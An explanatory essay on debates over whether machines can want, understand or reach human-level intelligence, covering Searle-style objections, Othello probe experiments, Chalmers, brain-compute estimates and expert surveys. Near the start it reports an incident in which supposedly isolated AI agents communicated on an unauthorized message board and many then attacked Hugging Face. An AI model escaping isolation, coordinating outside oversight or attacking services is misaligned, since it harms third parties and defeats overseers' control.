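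Critics object to saying that computers "want" things. *Computers Don't Want* (Computational Complexity, 2025), by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, argues that a computer only follows instructions, and that our failure to understand a complicated program is no evidence that it has desires. Mind Matters (2025) adds that desires require a sense of self. Both may be right about desire in the ordinary sense. But Fortnow accepts that training may make an AI seem to pursue goals, and this behavior could be dangerous whatever we call it.

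A better objection is that Stockfish tries to win only by choosing chess moves, and does nothing to stop an opponent from closing the program. Similarly, a system might work out how to make the most paperclips, or the most staples, when someone asks, without pursuing either goal. The chess example shows that a machine can plan without being conscious, but not that a machine that plans well will pursue goals of its own in the wider world.

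Doomers answer that long, difficult tasks are different from chess. *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* argues that succeeding at such tasks is more or less the same as behaving as if one wants things. AI companies now build agents for these tasks, and the agents do not always stay within the limits people set. Nautilus' *Could AI Have Consciousness That Isn’t Human-Like?* (2026) describes how 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents found a way to communicate with one another on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who thinks consciousness requires a biological kind of nervous system, told the magazine that the incident had not changed his mind. He said such systems could do extraordinary things without having any inner life.

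### Smith-Ruiu's objection

The philosopher Justin Smith-Ruiu, responding to Yudkowsky and Soares's book in The Hinternet, accuses doomers of something close to a "motte-and-bailey" retreat, in which someone makes a bold claim, falls back on a safer one when challenged, and then carries on as if they had defended the bold one. The bold claim is that AI systems will develop malign intentions. The safer claim is that it doesn't matter whether they have intentions. Smith-Ruiu thinks that much of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument makes sense only if the machines become conscious.

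The accusation is historically weak. Smith-Ruiu says he has noticed the retreat in just the past two years or so, but Bostrom had already set consciousness aside in 2014, and MIRI wrote in 2015 that words like "goals" and "beliefs" were convenient but that its argument didn't depend on them. Smith-Ruiu also grants that Yudkowsky never promoted the idea that machines were about to become conscious.

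The point about prediction is more serious. Calling a machine's behavior "wanting" summarizes what it has done so far, but doomers need to predict what it will do in a situation that nobody has tested, such as a real chance to seize power. We can make such predictions about people because their wants usually last from one situation to another, whereas a thermostat stops keeping a room at the set temperature once its thermometer sticks. So doomers need to claim that something inside the machine, such as a lasting objective and a way of planning for it, would produce the same behavior in new circumstances. That claim goes beyond observed behavior, as Smith-Ruiu suspects, but it is about how the machine works and could be true of a machine that has no experiences.

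### The octopus and the parrot

Language models revived Searle's question in a form that is easier to test. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, told a story about an octopus:

1. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable.
2. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is excellent at finding statistical patterns.
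3. After a while, it can predict how B will reply to A. It cuts the cable and starts replying in B's place.
4. Small talk goes well. When A describes a newly built coconut catapult, the octopus can get by with vague praise.
5. Then an angry bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are and can't give useful advice.

Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning, which they defined as the link between words and what speakers intend to communicate about the world. They accepted that a system might learn some meaning if it were also trained on other things, such as pictures.

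Unlike Searle, they expected the lack of meaning to produce bad answers. Language models now give sensible advice about bears, which counts against that expectation. A defender can fairly reply that the models were trained on a great deal of text about bears, while the octopus had read only two people's messages. But that difference makes the story a poor guide to systems trained on much of what people have written. Many newer models also learn from images or from the results of running computer code, so they no longer learn from form alone.

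In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. "Stochastic" means governed by chance, and the phrase "stochastic parrot" describes a language model as a system that strings words together according to how likely they are to occur together, without reference to meaning. The paper warned that large models reproduce prejudice from their training data, use a lot of energy and can mislead readers, who naturally assume that fluent text has a mind behind it. People often use the phrase to dismiss fears about AI, but none of these harms requires the model to understand anything.

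A popular reply is that people may be parrots too. In HxLibraries' *Welcome to the Nebuchadnezzar*, the writer Heather Shayne Blakeslee asks whether any of us know why we said a sentence exactly as we did. We probably often don't, but this shows only that we are bad at observing our own minds. Researchers have to look inside a model to find out whether it merely strings words together.

### Looking for a board inside a network

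In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on a board with 64 squares, and each move flips some of the opponent's discs. They gave the model only lists of moves, such as "E3", with no description of the board. The lists came from about 20 million games that a computer generated by playing legal moves at random.

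After training, only about 0.01% of the model's predicted moves were illegal. It had not simply memorized games, because a model trained without any games that began with one of the four opening moves still did almost as well on those games. The researchers then trained a second, smaller network, called a probe, to work out what was on each square from the numbers inside the model. The probe was wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for a probe trained on an untrained model.

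A probe might find information that the model never uses. To check this, the researchers changed the model's internal numbers so that the probe would read one disc differently. The model then mostly predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even for some boards that could never occur in a real game. So the model had built something like a map of the board and was using it to predict moves.

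This is strong evidence against the parrot description, at least for Othello. It doesn't refute Searle, whose rulebook could also include instructions for keeping a diagram of the board in symbols he didn't recognize. He could follow them without knowing that he was playing a game. The evidence also doesn't show that language models have equally good maps of the world outside games, where there is no fixed list of legal moves.

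Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether good predictions require a good internal map. They trained a model on the orbits of planets in about 10 million simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict them very accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the forces acting on the planets. This should have been easy for a system that had learned Newton's law of gravity. But the forces it predicted fitted a nonsensical law, which changed when the researchers used a different sample of solar systems. Models trained on the board game Othello tended to confuse boards that allow the same next moves, which suggests that their maps keep mainly what they need for prediction.

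The orbit model was trained only on orbits, so it may be a poor guide to language models that were also trained on physics textbooks. But the experiment gives critics a better reason for doubt than the Chinese room does. A machine that relied on such shortcuts would probably make mistakes in unfamiliar situations, and it would face many such situations in trying to take power from humanity.

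## How did early AI safety advocates argue that human-level machines were possible?

In 2000 Yudkowsky and two donors founded the Singularity Institute, which renamed itself MIRI in 2013. "Singularity" here means the runaway progress that might follow once machines can design better machines, as Good had imagined. Before anyone would discuss whether human-level machines were dangerous, the institute's members often had to answer scientists and journalists who thought such machines were impossible or centuries away.

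The philosopher David Chalmers stated their case most carefully. He spoke at the institute's 2009 summit in New York and published his argument the following year. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) noted that most earlier discussion had taken place outside universities, on internet forums and in popular books. He set out numbered premises so that anyone who rejected his conclusion would have to say which premise was false.

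### Copying a brain

Chalmers's main argument relies on whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a brain's workings on a computer:

1. The human brain is a machine, meaning a system of parts that obey laws.
2. Before long, people will be able to emulate this machine.
3. If they emulate it, there will be human-level AI.
4. So, unless something prevents it, there will be human-level AI before long.

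By "before long" he meant within centuries. The things that might prevent it include a nuclear war or a decision not to build such machines. Chalmers sorted the best-known critics by the premise they reject:

| Premise | Who rejects it | Chalmers's reply |
|---|---|---|
| The brain is a machine | Lucas, and people who think an immaterial mind controls the brain | Every other organ seems to be a machine, and there is little evidence that the brain is different |
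| People will be able to emulate it | Dreyfus and Penrose | The artificial system need not be an ordinary computer, so it could use whatever physical processes the brain uses |
| An emulation would be AI | Searle and the philosopher Ned Block | For this argument, intelligence means behavior, whether or not the machine has a mind |

Chalmers is sympathetic to the view that consciousness is not physical, but he saw little reason to think that it affects behavior in a way no machine could copy.

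If the brain depends on undiscovered physics, as his reply to Penrose allows, engineers may have to wait for the discovery before they can build anything that uses it. The argument would then still support human-level machines some day, but give much less reason to expect them within any particular period.

A journal published 26 commentaries on Chalmers's paper. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, he counted about seven wholehearted skeptics among the commentators and complained that only three of them had engaged with his premises in detail. Some commentators worried that AI would leave out the body or human culture. Chalmers answered that engineers could give the machine a robot body, or simulate the brain's surroundings along with the brain. Igor Aleksander, an AI researcher, objected that people could not design a mind better than their own without fully understanding themselves. Chalmers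 replied that someone could copy a brain first and study the copy later.

Arkady Plotnitsky, a scholar of cultural studies, suggested that the brain might be too complex to emulate any time soon. Chalmers allowed one century to simulate cells and their connections, another for the remaining structure of the brain and a third for the body and its environment. He called these "seat-of-the-pants estimates". The emulation argument therefore had little to do with whether human-level machines would arrive soon enough to worry a reader in 2010.

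### Evolution has already done it once

Chalmers's second argument is shorter:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution did so, people can produce human-level AI before long.
3. So, unless something prevents it, there will be human-level AI before long.

Evolution produced intelligence without foresight or intent, while engineers can aim for it. Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, compared machine intelligence to flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it.

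Someone who believes that God guided evolution can reject the first premise. The second is more vulnerable, because evolution had a great deal of time and a whole planet. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that a computer would need to perform between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second to simulate a billion years of evolving nervous systems in one year. The fastest supercomputer of 2013 managed about 3.4 × 10¹⁶, so even the low estimate was some 300 trillion times faster. Engineers could presumably take shortcuts, since they would not need to simulate every nervous system, but nobody knows how much work that would save.

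Shulman and Bostrom also argued that the evolution of intelligence on Earth does not show that it was easy. Even if intelligent life arises on only one planet in a trillion, anyone who asks how hard it is for intelligence to evolve must live on one of those planets. Octopuses provide better evidence, because their ancestors separated from ours before either had much of a brain, and they still became fairly clever. This suggests that at least part of the process is not a freak accident. Chalmers accepted that these problems weakened the evolutionary argument and relied mainly on emulation.

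Neither problem affects the simpler argument that the brain is a physical system that does everything a mind does, using about three pounds of tissue and roughly 20 watts. An engineer could accept this argument and still not know how to build such a system.

### Bostrom's five routes

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that people might produce something much more intelligent than themselves in any of five ways:

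- **Artificial intelligence:** Programmers write a system that learns and perhaps improves itself.
- **Whole brain emulation:** Technicians scan a preserved brain in thin slices and run a model of it.
- **Biological enhancement:** Parents might select embryos, for example. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that choosing the best of ten could add about 11 IQ points, and the best of a hundred about 19.
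- **Brain–computer interfaces:** Surgeons implant devices that add to what a brain can do. Bostrom doubted this one, since a healthy person can get most of the same benefits from a computer on the desk.
- **Networks and organizations:** People connect their minds and work so well that the group becomes superintelligent.

Having several routes raises the chance that at least one leads somewhere. If each had a 30% chance of success and they were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be

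1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

This is the reverse of Carlsmith's argument, in which every step has to hold and each extra step lowers the total probability. But the routes are not really independent, because a collapse of civilization would block them all. Three of the five also begin with living people, so they do little to support the claim that a machine could match the human mind.

Emulation alone might also stop at the human level. Chalmers pointed out that copying a brain more accurately does not make it smarter. To go further, someone would have to modify the copy, run it faster or use it to discover another method. He thought machine learning and artificial evolution would be easier to improve once they had produced human-level intelligence.

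### How much computing does a brain do?

Some advocates tried to replace "some day" with a number. The roboticist Hans Moravec made one of the best-known estimates in 1998. He started with the retina, because engineers had written programs that did similar work:

1 million detections × 10 times a second × 100 instructions each = 10⁹ instructions a second

A human brain is about 100,000 times as large as a retina, so he multiplied again:

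10⁹ × 100,000 = 10¹⁴ instructions a second

Other methods gave very different answers. In 2008 Bostrom and Anders Sandberg, a colleague at Oxford, estimated that it would take about 10¹⁸ operations per second to emulate the brain as a network of firing neurons, and 10²² to include the electrical behavior of each cell in detail. Carlsmith reviewed the question in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough, and gave a less than 10% chance that the task needs more than 10²¹.

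Nvidia's B200, an AI chip that data centers use widely, performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers.

| Estimate | Operations per second | B200 chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10¹⁴ | One twentieth of a chip |
| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10¹⁵ | Half a chip |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, firing neurons | 10¹⁸ | 500 |
| Carlsmith, almost certainly enough | 10²¹ | 500,000 |
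| Sandberg and Bostrom, detailed cells | 10²² | 5 million |

The highest estimate is 100 million times the lowest, but the figures are still useful against critics who said the necessary hardware could never exist. The physicist Lawrence Krauss, for instance, argued that a computer with the capacity of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, over half of all the power humanity used. A B200 draws about a kilowatt, so even 500,000 of them would need about 500 megawatts, not counting cooling. That is far more than a brain's 20 watts, but 20,000 times less than Krauss's figure.

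A computer that performs as many operations per second as the brain still needs the right program. An operation is a single addition or multiplication, and a chip can do as many of them for a weather forecast. The fastest supercomputer of 2008, IBM's Roadrunner, was already about ten times as fast as Moravec's estimate of the brain, but nobody knew what instructions would make it think. The hardware also needs enough memory. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, and storing one byte for each would fill the memory of more than 500 B200 chips.

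The number isn't even a firm minimum, since a machine might do the same work with less computing. A chess program on a phone beats every human player with far less computing than most of these estimates assign to a brain.

### Allen against Kurzweil

The inventor Ray Kurzweil did most to popularize a date. His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity itself by 2045. In October 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves replied in MIT Technology Review with "The Singularity Isn't Near". AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out their argument roughly as follows:

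1. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware.
2. To get the software, people must understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch.
3. Understanding the brain by 2045 would require a massive acceleration in science. But science advances irregularly, and there is a "complexity brake": the more people learn about the brain, the more complicated the next level turns out to be.
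4. Duplicating a brain also requires understanding, because a scan does not show how the parts behave.
5. AI research is far from creating an equivalent from scratch, and it is not speeding up enough.
6. So there will be no human-level AI by 2045.

For the fourth step, Allen and Greaves used a comparison with birds, recounted in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*. A complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight, because you also need to know how the parts work together. This directly challenges Chalmers's second premise, if "before long" means decades. But Allen and Greaves did not think human-level machines were impossible. *Existential risk from AI* quotes them as writing that they "suppose this kind of singularity might one day occur".

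Kurzweil (2011) answered within about a week in *Kurzweil responds*, first suggesting that Allen had not read the book. He also denied that he wanted to copy a brain without understanding it. He wanted to learn how each type of neuron works and how the brain's modules connect, and then use the same methods to build intelligent machines. In Overcoming Bias' *Kurzweil Rejects Ems*, the economist Robin Hanson pointed out that this put Kurzweil on Allen's side against people who thought a brain could be emulated without such understanding.

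One of his two better replies was that software improves quickly too. He cited an industrial planning problem that computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of roughly 43,000. That is impressive, but programmers knew exactly what a solution to the planning problem looked like, while nobody in 2011 could specify common sense that way.

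His other reply was about the genome. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters, and each takes two bits to record:

3 billion × 2 bits ÷ 8 = 750 million bytes

Much of the genome is repetitive. *Singularity Schtick*, a hostile column in Scientific American, quotes Kurzweil's estimate that it compresses to about 50 million bytes, "a level of complexity we can handle". In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he had estimated that the part describing the brain took up 23 million bytes, less than Microsoft Word. Describing the connections in an adult brain would take about a million times as much. Kurzweil explained that the genome specifies a process of growth, and that chance and experience supply the rest.

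Biologists were scathing. Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, objected that the genome is only a starting point, and that later activities and interactions keep adding information. Kurzweil largely agreed, but said he had never proposed to work out the brain from its DNA and had meant only that a comparable system would not need trillions of lines of code.

He was right on that narrow point. The program that trains a language model is short, and the finished model gets nearly all of its content from the training data. But a program's length is a poor guide to how long it will take to discover, so the genome's length was not evidence for the 2029 date.

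AI Impacts judged that Allen had not given enough evidence about the speed of research to settle the matter. His weakest assumption, which Greaves shared, turned out to be that advanced software would first require a scientific understanding of human cognition. Researchers instead trained large networks that became very capable before anyone understood how either the networks or the brain worked. Kurzweil had expected brain science to contribute much more than it did.

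### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng led AI research at the Chinese internet company Baidu, after doing similar work at Google and teaching at Stanford. In a February 2015 interview, available as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he compared trying to stop AI from turning evil to "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He said the problem might become real in hundreds or thousands of years, but he saw no productive way to work on it now. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that he repeated the comparison in March 2016, while warning that robots would take people's jobs.

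Journalists and critics often repeated the line as though Ng had called human-level machines a fantasy. In the same interview, he said that people attach too much mysticism to creativity and that it would not always be beyond computers. He doubted existing methods because translation programs had been trained on nearly all the text that exists in both English and Chinese, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, and still translated much worse than people. He concluded that people learn by a very different algorithm and that human-level AI would need significantly different ideas.

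He was probably right that people learn differently, since language models also need vastly more text than a child does. But these models now translate very well, so a machine can evidently make up for inefficient learning with more data and computing power. *AI Risk Skepticism* quotes a reply that the Mars comparison fails because nobody was trying to move billions of people there, whereas companies were already spending heavily on more capable AI. According to the reply, a better comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe.

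Floridi also based his dismissal of true AI on the machines of the day. His example in *Should we be afraid of AI?* was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that absorbed abuse from Twitter users in March 2016 and began praising Hitler. Microsoft removed it after 16 hours. Tay showed only that one product was bad, much as the narrow machines known to Turing's critics showed only what those machines could do.

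A more authoritative denial came from Stanford that September. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, had asked a panel of 17 experts to describe how AI would affect a typical North American city by 2030. In a passage reproduced in AI100's *Overview*, the panel wrote that no race of superhuman robots was "on the horizon or probably even possible". A fifteen-year forecast could support the claim that no such robots were on the horizon, but the overview gives no argument that they are probably impossible, which is a claim about all future technology.

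In gotcha!'s *Artificial intelligence wants to be your bro, not your foe*, the physicist Max Tegmark calls the claim controversial and says some AI researchers find it too pessimistic. Oren Etzioni, a member of the panel, replies that "the fearmongering is not based on any data". Ten years later, a third AI100 panel described a technology that had "outrun both expectations and governance", according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026).

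### Rutherford's moonshine

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the leading textbook on AI, also objected to the Stanford report. He agreed that AI was not an imminent threat but rejected the suggestion that there was no long-term risk. Ng's interviewer had dismissed Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking as people who did not know the technology well, which was hard to say of Russell. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) treats his 2019 book *Human Compatible* as proof that top scientists now took AI safety seriously. It half-jokingly cites the rule that a distinguished elderly scientist is almost certainly right to call something possible and very probably wrong to call it impossible.

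In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) used an example from nuclear physics to answer critics who thought that superintelligence was centuries away, if it ever came. On September 11, 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading authority on radioactivity, dismissed hopes of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day, the physicist Leo Szilard refuted him by thinking of a nuclear chain reaction that neutrons could sustain.

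The story is a good reason not to treat an expert's confidence as proof, though its details are less dramatic. Szilard did not yet know of an element that would work, and he first saw uranium release the neutrons he needed on March 3, 1939, more than five years later. The first reactor ran in December 1942. Experts are also sometimes right to call things impossible. Physicists reject perpetual motion because a known law of physics forbids it, whereas Rutherford knew only that the existing methods used more energy than they released. Like Rutherford, critics such as Ng and Allen had good evidence about existing methods but no law that ruled out better ones.

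### Answering the critics one at a time

Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute and then MIRI from 2011 to 2015, answered many critics individually. Muehlhauser (2015), in *Replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety risks*, collected nine of his own answers and eleven entries by other people, and labeled most of them with the mistake he thought each critic had made. He labeled Ng's mistakes "timelines" and "malevolence confusion", the latter meaning the belief that people who worry about AI expect it to turn evil. He labeled Krauss's "power requirements". His labels for Etzioni included "convergent instrumental goals", which are aims, such as acquiring resources, that would help a machine with almost any objective.

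Six of Muehlhauser's nine answers were labelled "timelines". Very few entries on the whole list, including replies to the computer scientist Ernest Davis and the nuclear security specialist Edward Moore Geist, were about whether human-level or superhuman machines were possible. The list is one advocate's selection, but it suggests that by 2015 the critics who wrote about AI risk were mostly disputing when such machines would arrive and what goals they would have.

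"On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines", a 2017 parody, mocks those who still denied that human-level machines were possible. It gives seven reasons why no machine could ever be larger than a human, including that nobody can define "human-level largeness" and that a person and a machine together will always be larger than the machine alone. The parody is effective against critics who think superhuman intelligence is impossible because intelligence is vaguely defined, but it doesn't show that intelligence is as easy to increase as size.

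### Did anyone have good grounds for a date?

Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. The novelist Vernor Vinge, who introduced the term "singularity" in this sense, said in 1993 that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030. In 1996 the young Yudkowsky chose 2021 by extrapolating the speed of computers, but he later withdrew both the date and the method.

Extrapolating computer speed was a bad way to predict when machines would match the brain, even if the trend continued. Estimates of the brain's computing power range from 10¹⁴ to 10²², a factor of 100 million, or about 27 doublings. If computers double in speed every two years, the date at which an affordable computer matches the brain could fall anywhere within a period of more than 50 years, and the computer would still need a program that someone had to write.

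Chalmers rejected extrapolation from hardware for this second reason. He said in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but thought it more likely than not before 2100. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci had already objected to the version of the argument that Chalmers gave in a 2009 lecture. In Rationally Speaking (2009), he argued that nobody can extrapolate a trend in intelligence without understanding what causes intelligence. When Pigliucci raised this, Chalmers denied having used the word "extrapolation", but several colleagues Pigliucci checked with all remembered Chalmers using it.

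Pigliucci's objection is strong against predictions of when human-level machines will arrive but weak against the claim that they are possible, which does not depend on a trend. The arguments from emulation and evolution, and the existence of brains, give good reason to think that a machine could match the mind, but they are about as consistent with a wait of three hundred years as with one of twenty. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepted these arguments but rejected Kurzweil's schedule in *The Singularity Is Far*, where he wrote that he would salute machines that made people obsolete if they argued for their rights with originality and wit.

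Kurzweil was still predicting human-level AI for 2029 in IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away*, a 2017 collection of experts' forecasts. In 2026, with AI systems proving famous conjectures, that looks much better than Ng's forecast of hundreds or thousands of years. Kurzweil deserves some credit, because faster computers did matter enormously. But he could not have known that training larger networks on more data would work so well. John McCarthy, a founder of the field, was more candid about the evidence in 2002, when he said that human-level AI needed new ideas and might take five years or 500.

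## How many experts thought it would never happen, and how has that changed?

McCarthy's range of five to 500 years was one man's guess. Pollsters have surveyed groups of AI researchers since 1972, and the share who answered "never" has varied from about 1% to 41%. Most of that variation comes from differences in the questions and the respondents, so it does not show that doubt has steadily disappeared.

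### Two early polls

In 1972, the year Dreyfus published *What Computers Can't Do*, the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how many years it would take to produce "computing exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reprints the results: 1% said ten years, 17% said 20, 19% said 50 and 25% said more than 50. Those figures add up to only 62%, so they may be numbers of people rather than percentages. In that case, about 40% of those who answered expected it to take more than 50 years.

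The results show no option for "never", so anyone who held that view probably chose "more than 50 years" or left the question blank. Michie also asked these specialists, half a century before ChatGPT, about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called it "negligible", but most of the others called it "substantial".

The highest figure for "never" comes from AI@50, a conference held at Dartmouth College in July 2006 for the fiftieth anniversary of the summer workshop that launched AI as a field. Participants voted electronically on when machines would be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 who voted, 50 (41%) said never and another 50 said it would take more than 50 years. The wording echoed the proposal for the original workshop, which had conjectured that a machine could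 be made to simulate every feature of intelligence, so those who said never were apparently rejecting the field's founding idea.

AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* reports two reasons for caution from Luke Muehlhauser. Many of the voters were probably students, and some may have taken "every other aspect" to include consciousness. Other votes on the same day support his point about the wording. Only 14% said people would never understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought, and 21% said the same about the brain's basic mental steps. Fewer people voted on those questions, but many of the 41% seem to have been objecting to the word "every".

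### A box marked "never"

In 2012 and 2013 Müller and Bostrom questioned four groups: people who had attended a conference on the philosophy of AI, people at two conferences on AGI, members of the Greek association for AI, and 100 of the most-cited living authors in the field. They wanted to know when there would be machines that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of this, or ticked a box marked "never". Of the 170 who replied:

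- 2 people (1.2%) said that the chance would never reach 10%.
- 7 people (4.1%) said that it would never reach 50%.
- 28 people (16.5%) said that it would never reach 90%.

Although 16.5% of respondents ticked "never" for a 90% chance of such machines, the share who thought them impossible was probably closer to 1.2%. Someone who expected the chance to level off at 80% would also have ticked "never" for 90%. The median respondent who gave a date saw a 50% chance by 2040.

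This is hard to reconcile with the 17.8% who ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim" in a list of research approaches that might help. Most of them must also have given a date for at least a 10% chance, so perhaps they misread the option.

Some of the best-known doubters refused to take part. Dreyfus, who had been a main speaker at the philosophy conference, replied, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". Only 31% of the people invited answered, and more than 40% of the responses came from the AGI conferences, whose members had an obvious reason to believe in AGI. Suppose that a third of the 379 people who did not reply thought that machines would never do most jobs. The share among everyone invited would then be

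(7 + 126) / 549 ≈ 24%

instead of 4%. Nobody knows whether non-respondents thought this. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 of them to answer and got three replies, which did not suggest that they were more skeptical but were far too few to settle it.

Some respondents still raised the older arguments in their remarks, which are collected in *Questionnaire Experts Comments*. Mark Bishop, who extended Searle's argument, answered "never" because, although machines might match people in separate fields, combining those abilities would take a kind of understanding he could not imagine an algorithm having. An anonymous respondent wrote that AI would go nowhere worthwhile until researchers dealt with Dreyfus's objections. The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers did not think Gödel's theorem was a barrier to AI, but offered it as an example of how an unexpected barrier can appear. The cognitive scientist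 Tom Ziemke complained that most of the questions made sense only to people who believed such machines were possible.

### Etzioni's poll

Oren Etzioni, who sat on the Stanford panel that doubted superhuman robots, thought Bostrom had asked the wrong people. In 2016 he asked the fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), distinguished researchers whom the association elects, when they expected superintelligence. Inverse reports that he used Bostrom's definition, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 fellows replied, 41% of those he asked. None expected superintelligence within ten years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years, and 25% thought it would never happen.

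Etzioni presented this as reassurance in *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity* (MIT Technology Review, 2016). But he had asked the fellows when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Stuart Russell, who had been warning about the danger for years, was among those who answered "more than 25 years". He and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in the same magazine, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, that the case for concern did not depend on superhuman machines arriving soon.

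The 25% still matters, because these were senior people in the field. But it is not directly comparable with Müller and Bostrom's results, since a person can believe that machines will do most jobs and still doubt that they will ever surpass the best scientists at science. Etzioni also gave respondents only four choices, so someone who thought superintelligence extremely unlikely could only answer "never".

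### The same question three times

The research group AI Impacts has run the largest surveys, in 2016, 2022 and 2023. It invited people who had recently published at leading AI conferences and asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the year by which the combined forecast gave an even chance:

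- **2016 (352 respondents):** 2061
- **2022 (738 respondents):** 2060
- **2023 (2,778 respondents):** 2047

The forecast date barely changed over six years, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than one. ChatGPT's release during that shorter period seems the most likely explanation. AI Impacts invited authors from six publications in 2023 instead of two, but those from the original two gave much the same answers as the rest.

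We can learn less from these surveys about how many people thought it would never happen. Respondents could type "never" or "infinity" instead of a number. In 2023 the researchers recorded those answers as 100 million years, but they did not report in their article how many there were.

The dates also depended heavily on how the researchers put the question. People asked for the year when the chance would reach 50% put it 17 years away, while others asked for the probability at fixed dates gave answers that implied 34 years. The researchers asked another group when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, and the group's combined forecast did not reach a 50% chance until 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation at about the same time, not 69 years later. If a change of wording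 can move the answer by 69 years, the forecasters cannot have a very definite idea of what is coming.

### Surveys that asked about something else

In 2022 another group surveyed researchers who publish on language technology, and 327 people answered. Grace and colleagues report that 36% thought AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Those who disagreed might have thought such powerful AI was impossible, or that it would be safe.

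In a survey published with AAAI's (2025) report on the future of AI research, 76% of 475 researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI, according to TechSpot. Scaling means using more computing power, data and parameters. People often cite the survey as evidence that experts reject AGI, but the question was about a method, like a similar one in Field's survey. Someone who expected a new method to succeed in 2030 could have answered "very unlikely". Russell, who contributed to the report, criticized the huge investments in scaling, yet he remains one of the most prominent people to warn about AI.

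Two thirds of the respondents were academics, according to The Decoder. In *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, suggests that academics may be more sceptical because people who think highly of current techniques are more likely to join the companies using them. The same article quotes Kristian Kersting, a leading German AI researcher, as saying that computers will take a long time to match human intelligence, "if ever". So some experts still doubted in 2025 that machines could match the human mind, but the AAAI survey does not show how many.

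The newest large survey comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the institute asked a panel of AI experts how likely it was that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that can do at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than nine out of ten professionals, at no more than five times the cost. The median estimate was 80% among both the experts and the "superforecasters", people with exceptional records of predicting events.

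The institute also asked when this would happen if it did, and the experts' median answer was 2050. This does not mean that they gave an even chance of AGI by 2050. Combining the two answers gives roughly

80% × 50% = 40%

by 2050 and 80% × 75% = 60% by 2065, so the overall chance passes 50% somewhere between those years. The missing 20% is not a vote for "never" either. It includes AGI that arrives after 2100 and systems that meet the definition but fail to convince the panel.

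### Which polls can we compare?

| Year | Who answered | What the question was about | "Never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 67 computer scientists | When computing would reach adult human intelligence | No such option shown |
| 2006 | 123 people at AI@50 | When machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence | 41% |
| 2012–13 | 170 people from four groups | When machines could do most professions | 1.2%, 4.1% or 16.5%, depending on the probability |
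| 2016 | 80 AAAI fellows | When superintelligence would arrive | 25% |
| 2016, 2022, 2023 | 352, 738 and 2,778 AI authors | When machines could do every task better and more cheaply | Share not reported |
| 2022 | 327 language researchers | Whether AI could cause a catastrophe | Not asked |
| 2025 | 475 researchers, mostly academics | Whether scaling current approaches would produce AGI | Not asked |
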